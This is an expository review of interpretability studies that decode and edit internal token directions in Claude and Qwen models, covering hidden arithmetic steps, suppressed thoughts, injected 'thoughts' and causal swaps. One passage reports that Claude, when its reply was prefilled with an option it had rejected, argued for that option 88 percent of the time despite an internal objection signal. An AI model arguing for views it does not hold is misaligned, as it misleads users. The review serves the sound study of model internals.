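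These are chosen examples, and the technique is useful only when a component's scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Reading the weights also shows only which words a component is aligned with, not how much the model depends on that component for a given prompt.

### Steps of a calculation

The clearest sequence of decoded words comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly answers the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate results are 21, the sum in brackets, and 42, its double. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens ranks none of these three numbers highly in the first third of the network. They then rise together and separate at around 71 percent of the depth. The number 21 reaches the top of the list first, 42 follows about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 gets there only in the final layers.

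The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart, so 21 and 42 are separated by only two sampled layers. Both climb together before that, so the earlier readouts may reflect numbers of roughly the right size rather than finished results. The team also decomposed each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's states on the same problem into a few token directions. The entries they grouped with 21 included "twent", 26 and 29. The decomposition also contained "doubled", but never the 2 from the prompt, as though the model had merged "times two" into a single operation.

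The readouts appear in the same order as the steps of the calculation, so they are probably related to it. But decoding alone can't rule out that 21 is a by-product that later layers ignore. Anthropic tested this separately by editing the states at these depths.

### Thinking of one thing while writing another

The decoded numbers in the arithmetic prompt lead to the answer, but decoded words can also be unrelated to what the model is writing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" is the top decoded word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranks near it. Other layers give "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the final layers, the readout changes to "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

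When the model is told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same token goes from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", and then to "seven". In a harder version, the model has to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the readout includes "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty", so the count seems to be approximate.

The researchers repeated these tests over many prompts, with several phrasings of each instruction. For the first two tasks, they counted a trial as a success if the target was the top word at any layer and any position, which is a lenient criterion. The target almost never appeared when nothing in the prompt referred to it. It appeared on a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and larger models tended to do better. When the model was told to ignore the target, the rate was much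 lower but still above zero.

For fruit-type concepts and arithmetic, the target appeared almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt asked the model to concentrate on it. When the prompt said "do not think about X", the target appeared about as often as when it was only mentioned. Much of what looks like holding a thought on request may therefore be the effect of having read about it. The "ignore" condition is better evidence of control, because it brought the rate well below that of a mention alone.

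The team also asked the model to think about two things at once. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and the answer to a calculation rarely appeared together. When one of them was in the top ten at a token, the other was too 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a control that took the two from separate prompts. The pairing affected the calculation more than the concept, reducing how often the answer appeared from 95 percent of trials to 72 percent.

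None of these readouts shows whether the hidden words affect later computation. Claude copies the sentence correctly either way, so its output doesn't show whether "orange" had any effect.

### Three ranges of depth

In all these examples, the J-lens gives mostly noise in the early layers, then words about the task, then the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* checks this pattern with several statistics, which change at similar depths.

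| Measure | First third | About 38 to 92 percent | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of similarities among token directions | Alike across these layers | Alike across these layers, unlike the first third | Different again |
| Peakedness of the readout | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word across positions | Near chance | High | Falls back toward chance |
| Match with the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
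| Share of the stream's dimensions that token directions span | Small | Large | Larger |

For the first row, the researchers measure the similarity between every pair of token directions at one layer, then compare the results with those from another layer. This shows whether tokens keep the same neighbours, even if all the directions have moved.

Excess kurtosis measures peakedness. It is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values lie far from the rest. A high value here means a few tokens score far above the others, as expected if the state pointed to particular words. The persistence test checks how often the top word at one position is also the top word a few positions later, and compares this with shuffled positions. A topic such as citrus fruit should last for many tokens, whereas a prediction of the next token should change at nearly every one.

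The study calls the early range "sensory", the middle range the "workspace" and the late range "motor". "Workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness in which many brain processes share a small pool of information. These names imply more than the statistics show, since the statistics describe only what the lens gives at each depth, not what the model does with it.

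The boundaries are also less sharp than the numbers make them seem. Some models change more gradually, and sampling only some of the layers exaggerates the jumps. The researchers call their choice of the upper boundary somewhat post hoc. The next token also sometimes appears in the middle range.

### Are the early layers really empty?

The researchers don't know whether the noise in the first third of the layers comes from the model or from the lens. Early layers may do low-level work, such as parsing, that has no natural description in words. Or they may hold concepts that the model could put into words, but in a form the J-lens can't read because its average has to summarise everything between that layer and the output.

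The second possibility is plausible for two reasons. The J-lens's early token directions span only a small share of the stream's dimensions, and whatever the state contains outside that share doesn't affect the lens's scores. Ostrow's group showed that averaging can also cancel strong effects.

The logit lens found no answer in the first half of Llama 2, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) likewise got more interpretable words from the middle layers of a Llama model onward when it decoded a French sentence. But on Gemma-3-4B, the J-lens decoded "spider" several layers before the logit lens did. The depth at which a word first appears therefore depends partly on the lens, and a better lens might find words earlier. The 38 percent figure for Claude is safer to treat as the latest depth at which words become available than as the depth where they first form.

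### Half one country, half another

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes one experiment that looks for a change at this depth without relying on the lens. The researchers take a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and fill the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At α = 0 the input is purely country B, and at α = 1 it is purely country A. They increase α from 0 to 1 and record the state h(α) at that position in every layer. Then they calculate how far the state has moved from B's state toward A's, which one can write as

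share = ⟨h(α) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / |h(1) − h(0)|²

This share is always 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so only the values in between are informative. Over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the share in early layers rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 on the 100-point scale, it stayed near 0 until α reached some threshold, then jumped to near 1.

An average near one half could come from trials that are all near 0.5 or from a mix of trials near 0 and near 1, so the team also looked at single trials with the most ambiguous blend. Most trials were near 0.5 in early layers but clustered near 0 and near 1 in later ones, which means the model had settled on one country in each sentence. About halfway through the network, the part of the state along J-lens directions had already split into two clusters, while the rest of the state was still near the middle in many trials.

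This is the best evidence that something changes in the model itself at around the depth where the readouts become clear. But the change is spread over many layers. The range of α over which the share goes from 10 to 90 percent shrinks steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so much of the sharpening happens before the supposed boundary. The change may also have little to do with words, because a stack of nonlinear layers could well push an unfamiliar blend toward one of two familiar inputs whether or not the model has to name them.

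The experiment also suggests that words can sometimes be read out in early layers. When the input was clearly one country, its name began to rise in the J-lens readout after only a few layers, though the most ambiguous blends didn't give a clear readout until layer 38. These results show what can be recovered from the state, but they don't show that later layers use the country's token direction.

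### Before and after post-training

A base model is trained only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, which in Anthropic's case is the character Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the same model before and after post-training and finds that post-training changes which words can be decoded, even when the text is identical.

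In one prompt, a user says they have taken Tylenol and that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is normal, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the post-trained model's readout includes "safe" for the lower dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The base model's readout is "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

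The researchers suggest that a post-trained model no longer has to predict what the user will write next, so it can use those positions to prepare its reply. They found the same tendency in three small sets of prompts:

- In ten prompts where a user innocently describes something hazardous, words such as "danger" and "toxic" ranked high while the model was still reading.
- In nine prompts that mention a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" did the same.
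- In seven prompts that ask the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet, the item it later named was often already decodable.

In the base model, these words usually appeared only once the reply had begun. But the base model gave similar replies, so it must have been able to work out that a dose was dangerous by the time it answered. The readouts show that post-training makes this assessment available as words earlier, not that the base model lacks it. The sets are small, and the team chose the reaction words for the first two.

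In a second comparison, on disagreement, the team first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then prefilled the start of its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the token "BUT" appeared strongly in the post-trained model's readout. It was much weaker in the base model. It was also much weaker when the prefilled text gave the option Claude preferred, a factual error, or an implausible choice attributed to someone else.

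The control with the preferred option shows that "BUT" is not simply a habit of qualifying anything controversial, because the topic is just as controversial when Claude gets its own choice. Still, Claude rarely voiced the objection. In 88 percent of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11 percent it ended its turn. When the prefilled answer was a factual error or an implausible choice, Claude defended it only 3 percent of the time. "BUT" therefore indicates that the choice conflicts with Claude's stated preference, though the experiment doesn't show that it influences what Claude writes next.

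The words decoded from the post-trained model also differ when it is playing a character. At the marker that opens its turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often rank high if it has been playing a character such as a demon or a poet, but not when it is answering as Claude. In the base model, neither word ever ranks high on the same transcripts.

The hardest readout to interpret comes from telling the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copies a sentence. The forbidden concept still shows up in the readout of both the base and post-trained models. Words beginning with "fail" also appear in 93 percent of trials in the post-trained model and 17 percent in the base model, while "damn" appears in 82 percent and 30 percent. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appear when the instruction is to think about the concept.

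The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model assessing its own thinking, but acknowledge that the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Separating the two would require trials in which the model suppressed the thought, but there were hardly any because the forbidden concept reached the top five at some point in nearly every trial.

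## Does changing a token direction change the computation?

Researchers test whether a model uses a decoded word by changing it and looking at the answer. For example, if a model works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has by first representing "spider", replacing that representation with one for "ant" should change the answer from eight to six.

### The swap

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this change with a swap. Take the direction of the source token (spider) and that of the target token (ant), and make them the two columns, v_s and v_t, of a matrix V. The edit to a state h is then

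c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by V† gives the weights c_s and c_t for which the weighted sum of the two directions is as close as possible to h. The function σ swaps the two weights.

The cat-and-dog example needs a third dimension to show what the swap does not change. Let cat be (1, 0, 0), dog be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state be (2, 0.5, 5).

1. The weights are c = (1.625, 0.625), as in two dimensions.
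2. Exchanging them gives (0.625, 1.625), a change of (−1, 1).
3. The edit therefore removes one unit of cat and adds one unit of dog, which comes to (−0.4, 0.8, 0).
4. The new state is (1.6, 1.3, 5).

Cat's score falls from 2 to 1.6 and dog's rises from 1.6 to 2. The swap is exact because the two directions have the same length. The third coordinate is still 5, so whatever the model was storing there is unchanged.

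Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

A swap therefore steers the state along the difference between two token directions. Its strength depends on how much more of the source direction than of the target direction the state contained. The swap has little effect if the source direction was barely present.

### Changing an unspoken step

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every token position changes the answer to 6. The word "ant" doesn't appear in the output. The edit changed which animal the model represented, and the later layers computed the number of legs from that.

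In a second example, about planning, the model is given the line "The soldier marched into the night," and continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model has written any of it. Swapping the "fight" direction for the "light" direction changes the ending to "morning light". The model writes "morning" before the rhyme, so the edit also affected a word leading up to the planned one.

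The swap also works across languages. For the Chinese prompt that asks for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the researchers exchanged the directions for the English tokens "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The English direction therefore affects the Chinese answer, which the Llama 2 readouts couldn't show. But that direction could still be a label for a concept that isn't specific to any language.

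In the last example, the prompt gives a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, and says that the latest outcome made the model either happy or sad. The model must answer with a single letter, either repeating the choice or switching. The prompt names both strategies, but only the appropriate one is strong in the readout. Exchanging the repeat-related and switch-related directions changes the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. "Switch" would mean A if the history had ended in B, so this result is hard to explain as a direct push toward one letter.

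The researchers then ran 50 two-hop factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a trial as a success if the model's top output became the answer that fits the replacement. This happened in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The criterion is strict because randomly damaging the state would seldom produce the right answer for a different animal or country.

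Earlier studies had also edited unspoken intermediates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* recounts that Li and colleagues (2024) decoded the intermediate entity from middle layers with the logit lens and redirected the answer by patching along the decoded directions. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They found that models identify the performer in early layers and the spouse only later, sometimes with too few layers left to complete the computation. For up to 66 percent of the wrong answers, copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected the answer in at least one case. *J-Space* adds that Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had already traced hidden reasoning steps and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

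Researchers already knew by 2026 that models compute intermediate steps. The swap adds a way to change those steps using directions that are labeled with words and that researchers can prepare from ordinary text before they see the prompt.

### One country, many questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether a direction's effect is specific to one prompt by applying the same edit to many questions. These include what the capital of France is, what language most people there speak and what continent it is on. Replacing the France direction with the China direction across a band of middle layers changes the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

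The full test has four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and twelve source-and-target pairs per question, for a total of 192 trials. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials, and a double-strength swap, which subtracts and adds twice as much, did so in 101. In the cat-and-dog example, doubling the change would move the state to (1.2, 2.1, 5), where dog leads cat by 2.4 to 1.2.

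The total of 76 combines very different results. Swapping countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words worked in none of 48. Swapping months worked some of the time, and swapping animals rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave its original answer, and the new answer often appeared further down its list of likely answers. The failed edits therefore seem more likely to have been too weak than to have broken the model.

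The researchers could largely predict the failures from the cosine similarity between the state and the source token's direction, measured in the unedited run and averaged over the relevant positions. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest. This similarity should matter because, in the simplified formula, the size of the edit depends on how much of the source is there to remove. Some of the edits therefore failed because the token's direction captured too little of the concept, and those failures are little evidence about whether the model uses it.

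It is therefore reasonable to think that many later operations use the same representation of a country, but the experiment at normal strength gives no support for this view of number words.

### Reporting a concept

Swaps also change what a model says it was thinking of. In one test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranks high in the readout at the colon just before the answer, but when the soccer direction is replaced with the rugby direction, the model says "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps reliably moved the replacement items toward the top of the model's likely outputs, though none had been in the top ten before.

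This is weak evidence about computation, because the J-lens is designed to find directions that make the model output particular words. A variant with a delay is more informative. *J-Space* reproduces the prompt, which tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" was also a top decoded word much earlier, at the comma after "If so" in the question. The model may have been getting its answer from the states at earlier positions. To test this, the researchers added the direction for another word, such as "lightning", throughout the user's turn. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected concept in most trials.

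The model did not say "lightning" elsewhere in its reply. The injected direction had a strong effect only where the model had to name a thought, so it was not a general push toward the word. But the researchers measured how highly the injected word ranked at the opening quotation mark where the model names the thought. This measurement shows which word the model names, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model can notice that someone has tampered with its state.

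### Splitting a concept in two

All of these edits use token directions, so they can't show whether changing other directions would work equally well. The model might also represent China along directions that don't correspond to any token. To test this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds a representation of each concept without the lens and then divides it.

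1. For an intermediate such as China, the researchers collect prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different questions about it. They average the model's states over these prompts and subtract the average for all intermediates. The result is a probe for China.
2. They approximate the probe with a non-negative sum of 25 J-lens directions. This J-space part typically explains 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, and the remainder holds the rest.
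3. They repeat the swap along only one of the two parts, using 90 two-hop prompts.

In a parallel test of verbal report, each concept vector is the model's state just before it answers "Tell me about" the concept, minus the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space part is a sum of 16 token directions and accounts for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

| What the swap exchanges | Two-hop prompts: new answer comes first | Verbal report: new item reaches the top five |
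|---|---|---|
| J-lens token directions | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The last row is from a test of whether the remainder affects the answer indirectly, through the J-space. If the remainder represents France, later layers might compute "France" from it and write that into the J-space, which would then change the answer. The researchers blocked this by holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run. Editing the remainder then had almost no effect on the answer.

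A small part of the concept vector, made of nameable directions, causes most of the redirection. Two details of the method slightly exaggerate the contrast.

In the report test, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length. A part with 6 or 7 percent of the variance has only about a quarter of the original vector's length, so the scaling makes it nearly four times as long relative to the remainder as it was originally. The test therefore doesn't compare the parts in the proportions the model uses. The injection experiment largely resolves this problem, because the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

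The blocking step raises a worry that is harder to dismiss. Holding the J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run, which represent China, keeps "France" out but also keeps "China" in place at every layer. The 6 percent result therefore shows that the remainder can't override the J-space part when the two conflict, but not that the model could do without the remainder when they match. Setting the coordinates to a neutral value would test more cleanly whether the model needs the remainder.

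### Does the method guarantee the result?

A J-lens direction is defined as one that makes a word more likely on average, so editing it should have some effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that some relationship between these directions and verbal report is expected by construction.

The two-hop swaps are better evidence that changing a token direction changes the computation. The definition gives us reason to expect that adding the ant direction will raise the score of "ant", but not that it will produce "6". For that, later layers have to process the edited state as they would an ordinary representation of an ant.

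This argument only partly protects the split test. Later layers respond to some directions much more than to others, and the J-lens finds directions they respond to. Removing those directions tends to leave a remainder that has less effect on later layers. Any method that splits a concept vector by its influence on the output would therefore leave a weak remainder, whether or not it used words. One could check this by splitting the probe along the directions that J amplifies most, without using the vocabulary. If that part redirected answers just as well, the effect would depend on how strongly later layers respond to a direction, and the words would be convenient labels.

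Even so, the definition doesn't explain how specific the effect is. The researchers fitted the lens to unrelated text, yet the J-space part it identified in each probe switched the answer to one particular alternative in 61 percent of cases.

### Is the answer already in the direction?

The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", since the two words are associated, and the direction for "ant" might overlap with the direction for "6". Swapping the animal directions would then swap the numbers directly, and the model would not have to look anything up.

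Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses a subtler version in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited and published. Suppose the direction for Paris is roughly the sum of a "Frenchness" direction and an "is a capital city" direction. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could compute the first from "champagne" and the second from "capital city" in parallel, then add them to get Paris without computing France as an intermediate step.

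The experiment with many questions can't rule out that the change replaced Frenchness with Chineseness. That would turn Paris into Beijing, French into Chinese and Europe into Asia, as the researchers found.

A better test is whether swapping the intermediate starts to work at earlier layers than swapping the answer. If the intermediate's direction works only because it contains some of the answer, both swaps should start to work at the same layers. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate's swap took effect earlier by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, or about four sampled layers. Nanda therefore considers the Frenchness explanation unlikely for Claude. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate changed the output much more than swapping the answer did.

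A second check uses arithmetic and makes the edit without the J-lens. In the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21 and then 42 before the answer, 49. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether Claude Opus 4.5 uses these intermediate results at the depths where they appear. For each result, the researchers average the states over many prompts where it has some other value, subtract the average over prompts where it has its true value, and add the difference to the stream at a single layer. If the model then uses 25 instead of 21 for the sum in brackets, for example, it should answer 57.

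Changing the first intermediate flipped the answer at around layer 71 on the 100-point scale and had no effect at earlier or later layers. Changing the second flipped it at around layer 79, and changing the final value flipped it only in the last few layers. The J-lens showed each number reaching the top at these same depths.

The first edit stops working after about layer 71, apparently because the model has already used the 21 by then. This is as important as the fact that the edit starts working at all. A model that computed everything in parallel and added up the results would have no obvious reason to show this order. The evidence comes from only one prompt, although the researchers tried many replacement values.

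### Can an edit create its own effect?

An edit can also change the output by activating a mechanism that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when chosen directions are edited.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is 0 for both, but later layers would respond if it changed. The diagonal direction (1, 1) separates cats from dogs because of the first coordinate. If we give the cat state (1, 0) the dog's value along the diagonal, it moves to (0, −1). The second coordinate is now −1, so later layers respond and the output changes. Since this coordinate is always 0 on ordinary inputs, the changed output doesn't show that we have found where the model keeps its information about cats and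 dogs.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion would include even intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions.

The J-lens would avoid this problem in the example. Later layers don't use the first coordinate, so the derivative along it is zero and the lens's direction lies entirely along the second. The cat and dog states both have 0 there, so the lens would decode nothing and a swap would change nothing. It also helps that the lens is computed from generic text, without searching for directions that make the swaps succeed.

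But the lens is an average over contexts. If later layers read the first coordinate in some contexts and the second in others, the average could well be the diagonal. In a context where they read only the second, a swap would again produce an artificial effect. The method alone doesn't rule this out, so experiments are needed to test it.

Two of the results above are evidence against the illusion. In the example, the difference between cat and dog is (2, 0), which splits into (1, 1) along the diagonal and a remainder of (1, −1). These two parts change the second coordinate in opposite directions, so if the illusion were producing the effect, swapping the remainder should move answers away from the replacement. In the split-probe test, swapping the remainder moved 28 percent of answers to the replacement. The arithmetic edits are stronger evidence. They add the average difference between real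 states, which in the example has a second coordinate of zero and would have no effect. These edits did change Claude's answers, at the depths where the J-lens showed the numbers, so the illusion can't explain the arithmetic result. It could still inflate the success rate of some swaps.

### Which lens finds the directions that matter?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens by the effects of editing their directions.

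On multi-hop prompts, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the model's output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses. When one intermediate was swapped for another, the J-lens directions produced the right new answer substantially more often than the others in all three Claude models. The swap result means more, because an edit can change the output a lot without changing it in the right way.

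Holding attention fixed while computing the lens's derivatives made little difference to reading, but it could increase the effect of an ablation.

The template lens, which gets its directions from passages that stop just before a given word, did about as well as the J-lens when the intermediate was a single token and much better when it was longer. For example, the model outputs "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the answer to "German". The same swap doesn't work with the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the closest it has to the full names. Over 112 pairs, 59 of which had multi-token names, the J-lens's success rate fell sharply as names got longer, while the template lens's did not.

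These two methods are very different but work about equally well on single tokens, so the J-lens directions probably approximate something in the model that neither lens defines. Nanda makes a similar argument in Dehaene and colleagues, and expects the approximation to cause more trouble for edits than for reading. An ablation removes only the part of a concept that the direction captures, and strengthening the edit to compensate also adds more of whatever the direction gets wrong.

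### Tests on an open model

Nanda had an advance draft of Anthropic's study, and with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia he repeated several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They fitted a J-lens to 25 passages of 128 tokens. Their results were mixed and appear in Dehaene and colleagues.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item a model reports | Weak but positive effect |
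| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which the team still counts as a success |
| Two-hop facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhyming poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The team judged the low scores on associations acceptable because their test allowed only one correct word for each prompt, and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones.

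Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate, which is a fair summary of the readouts but a generous one of the edits. On two-hop facts, the test of whether an edit changes an intermediate step or inserts the answer directly pointed to an intermediate step on Claude, but to a directly inserted answer on Qwen. Nanda suggests that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris were related in the simple additive way described above. He may be right, but the swaps on Qwen are still not good evidence of two-step reasoning, because they may have inserted the answer directly.

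The failures on poetry and arithmetic also matter because Nanda sees no good alternative explanation for the Claude results on these two tasks and the repeat-or-switch prompt. He thinks mistakes by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities could plausibly explain the failures. The team had to write new prompts for Qwen and didn't refine them much. A model that can't plan a rhyme or do the sum without writing out the steps has no intermediate to swap, so these failures don't contradict the results on Claude. But they leave the most persuasive examples supported only by one developer's tests of its own models.

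Other groups can now run their own checks. According to *J-Space*, Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, has published lenses for dozens of open models. Fitting a new lens doesn't take much compute. Nanda's team fitted one for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a far larger model, using only four passages and about an hour on eight H200 chips. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they didn't check it closely.

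Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). The same team also found that four such tokens came up in the readout when a sentence was ambiguous, as in crossword clues, puns and lines of verse without context. Anthropic had not reported this pattern. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the tokens appeared shortly before "song" or "poem" did.

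The team tested whether the model uses these directions by subtracting them while Qwen answered. When told that "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unedited model explained the pun, while the edited model praised the nutritional value of eggs. Across six prompts, with 50 replies to each, subtracting these directions made the model recognise puns, rhymes or requests for wordplay less often, and the drop was larger than with the control edits.

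If this holds up, a token direction can represent an operation the model is about to carry out as well as a concept it is processing. The evidence is preliminary. The team picked prompts on which the tokens were prominent and used the strongest edit that left the replies coherent. Subtracting the directions at any single position had no effect, and simply removing them mostly had none either. Nanda acknowledges that it is hard to be sure such a strong edit isn't just breaking the model.

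## Which tasks go on without the token directions?

Swapping one token direction for another changed Claude's answers about a spider's legs and the capital of France. Such a swap has no effect on other tasks, even when the decoded word is correct and ranks near the top of the list.

### Spanish, decoded but idle

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this with eight prose passages, each in a language that the text never names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets four kinds of task about each passage. The researchers then swap the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language, at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage when French replaces Spanish:

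| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language: a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Use the language: its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Use the language: the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

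For the last task, the researchers insert a French sentence into the Spanish text. The model still answers "Yes" after the swap. If it were comparing a label for the inserted sentence with a label for the rest, it would miss the change, because the swap would make both labels "French".

Across all eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in the four kinds of task. The model's answer followed the swap on essentially every trial when the task was to name or use the language, but hardly changed when the task was to continue the text or spot the intruder. One therefore cannot tell from the decoded words alone which tasks depend on "Spanish".

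The swap doesn't alter the passage tokens, so a model continuing the text can still get the language from the Spanish words. The contrast between the tasks still holds, because a model asked to name the language had access to the same words and output "French" anyway. But this does limit the result, because the Spanish direction may still affect the continuation through the passage tokens, where the test left it unchanged.

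### A count that appears on request

A second experiment in the same study uses eleven passages whose lines all break at about the same width. To continue such a passage properly, a model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers gave Claude three tasks, and in each one they swapped the directions for the numbers 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69 at every position. This is one of the passages:

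- When Claude simply continues the text, it breaks the lines at about the right column. No number words appear anywhere in the readout, and the swap doesn't move the line breaks.
- When Claude has to give the number of characters, it answers 46. Number words now appear at twenty positions, and the swap changes the answer to 65.
- When Claude has to give the first letter of that number, it answers "F", for "forty". Number words appear at even more positions, and the swap changes the answer to "S".

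An exact exchange would have turned 46 into 66, so the count may be approximate, as it was when Claude counted silently. The first-letter question is the most informative of the three. Claude never writes a number in its answer to that question, so the number words can't be in the readout merely because Claude is about to say them.

In the first task, Claude wraps the lines correctly while no number word is decodable, so it must hold the width in some other form. The failed swap adds little evidence for this. With no number directions present, there is almost nothing to swap, and the line breaks would stay the same whether or not such directions could affect them.

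Both experiments have gaps. The researchers swap "Spanish" only in the question, although it is clearly present. They swap number words at every position, but there is little to swap during line-wrapping. The most convincing evidence that a task doesn't use a word would come from swapping a strongly present word at every position and finding that the task goes on unchanged.

### Naming France and avoiding France

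The same direction at the same depth can matter for one question and not for another. This finding came out of an exchange with two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, who describe the exchange in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), their invited commentary on Anthropic's study. They suggested adapting a psychology test that asks people either to give the first response that comes to mind or to deliberately avoid it.

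In Anthropic's version, a sentence mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one task the model names the country the sentence describes, and in the other it names a country the sentence does *not* describe. The researchers kept 63 items of this kind, on which the model did both tasks reliably, and ablated the direction for the implied concept.

Ablating the "France" direction in late layers (75 to 92 on the 100-point scale) made the model less likely to answer "France" to either question. Ablating it in layers 38 to 54 barely changed how often the model named France when asked to, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. An equally large edit along the direction for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the model uses the early representation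 to suppress the obvious answer.

The fivefold figure starts from a low base because the researchers had selected items on which the model rarely failed. The naming result fits poorly with a simple account. Naming a country is the kind of report that depended on the token direction in the Spanish test, but here the model can do it with the direction removed in the early range. The direction matters for naming only in the late layers, where removing "France" makes "France" less likely almost by definition.

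### When later layers override a decodable answer

In these tests Claude produces the right output without relying on the decoded word. A model can also hold information about the right answer and then give a wrong one. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, testing twelve small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is".

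The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models were right about a third of the time, which is close to chance. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer almost every time, usually "1". The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly across the three.

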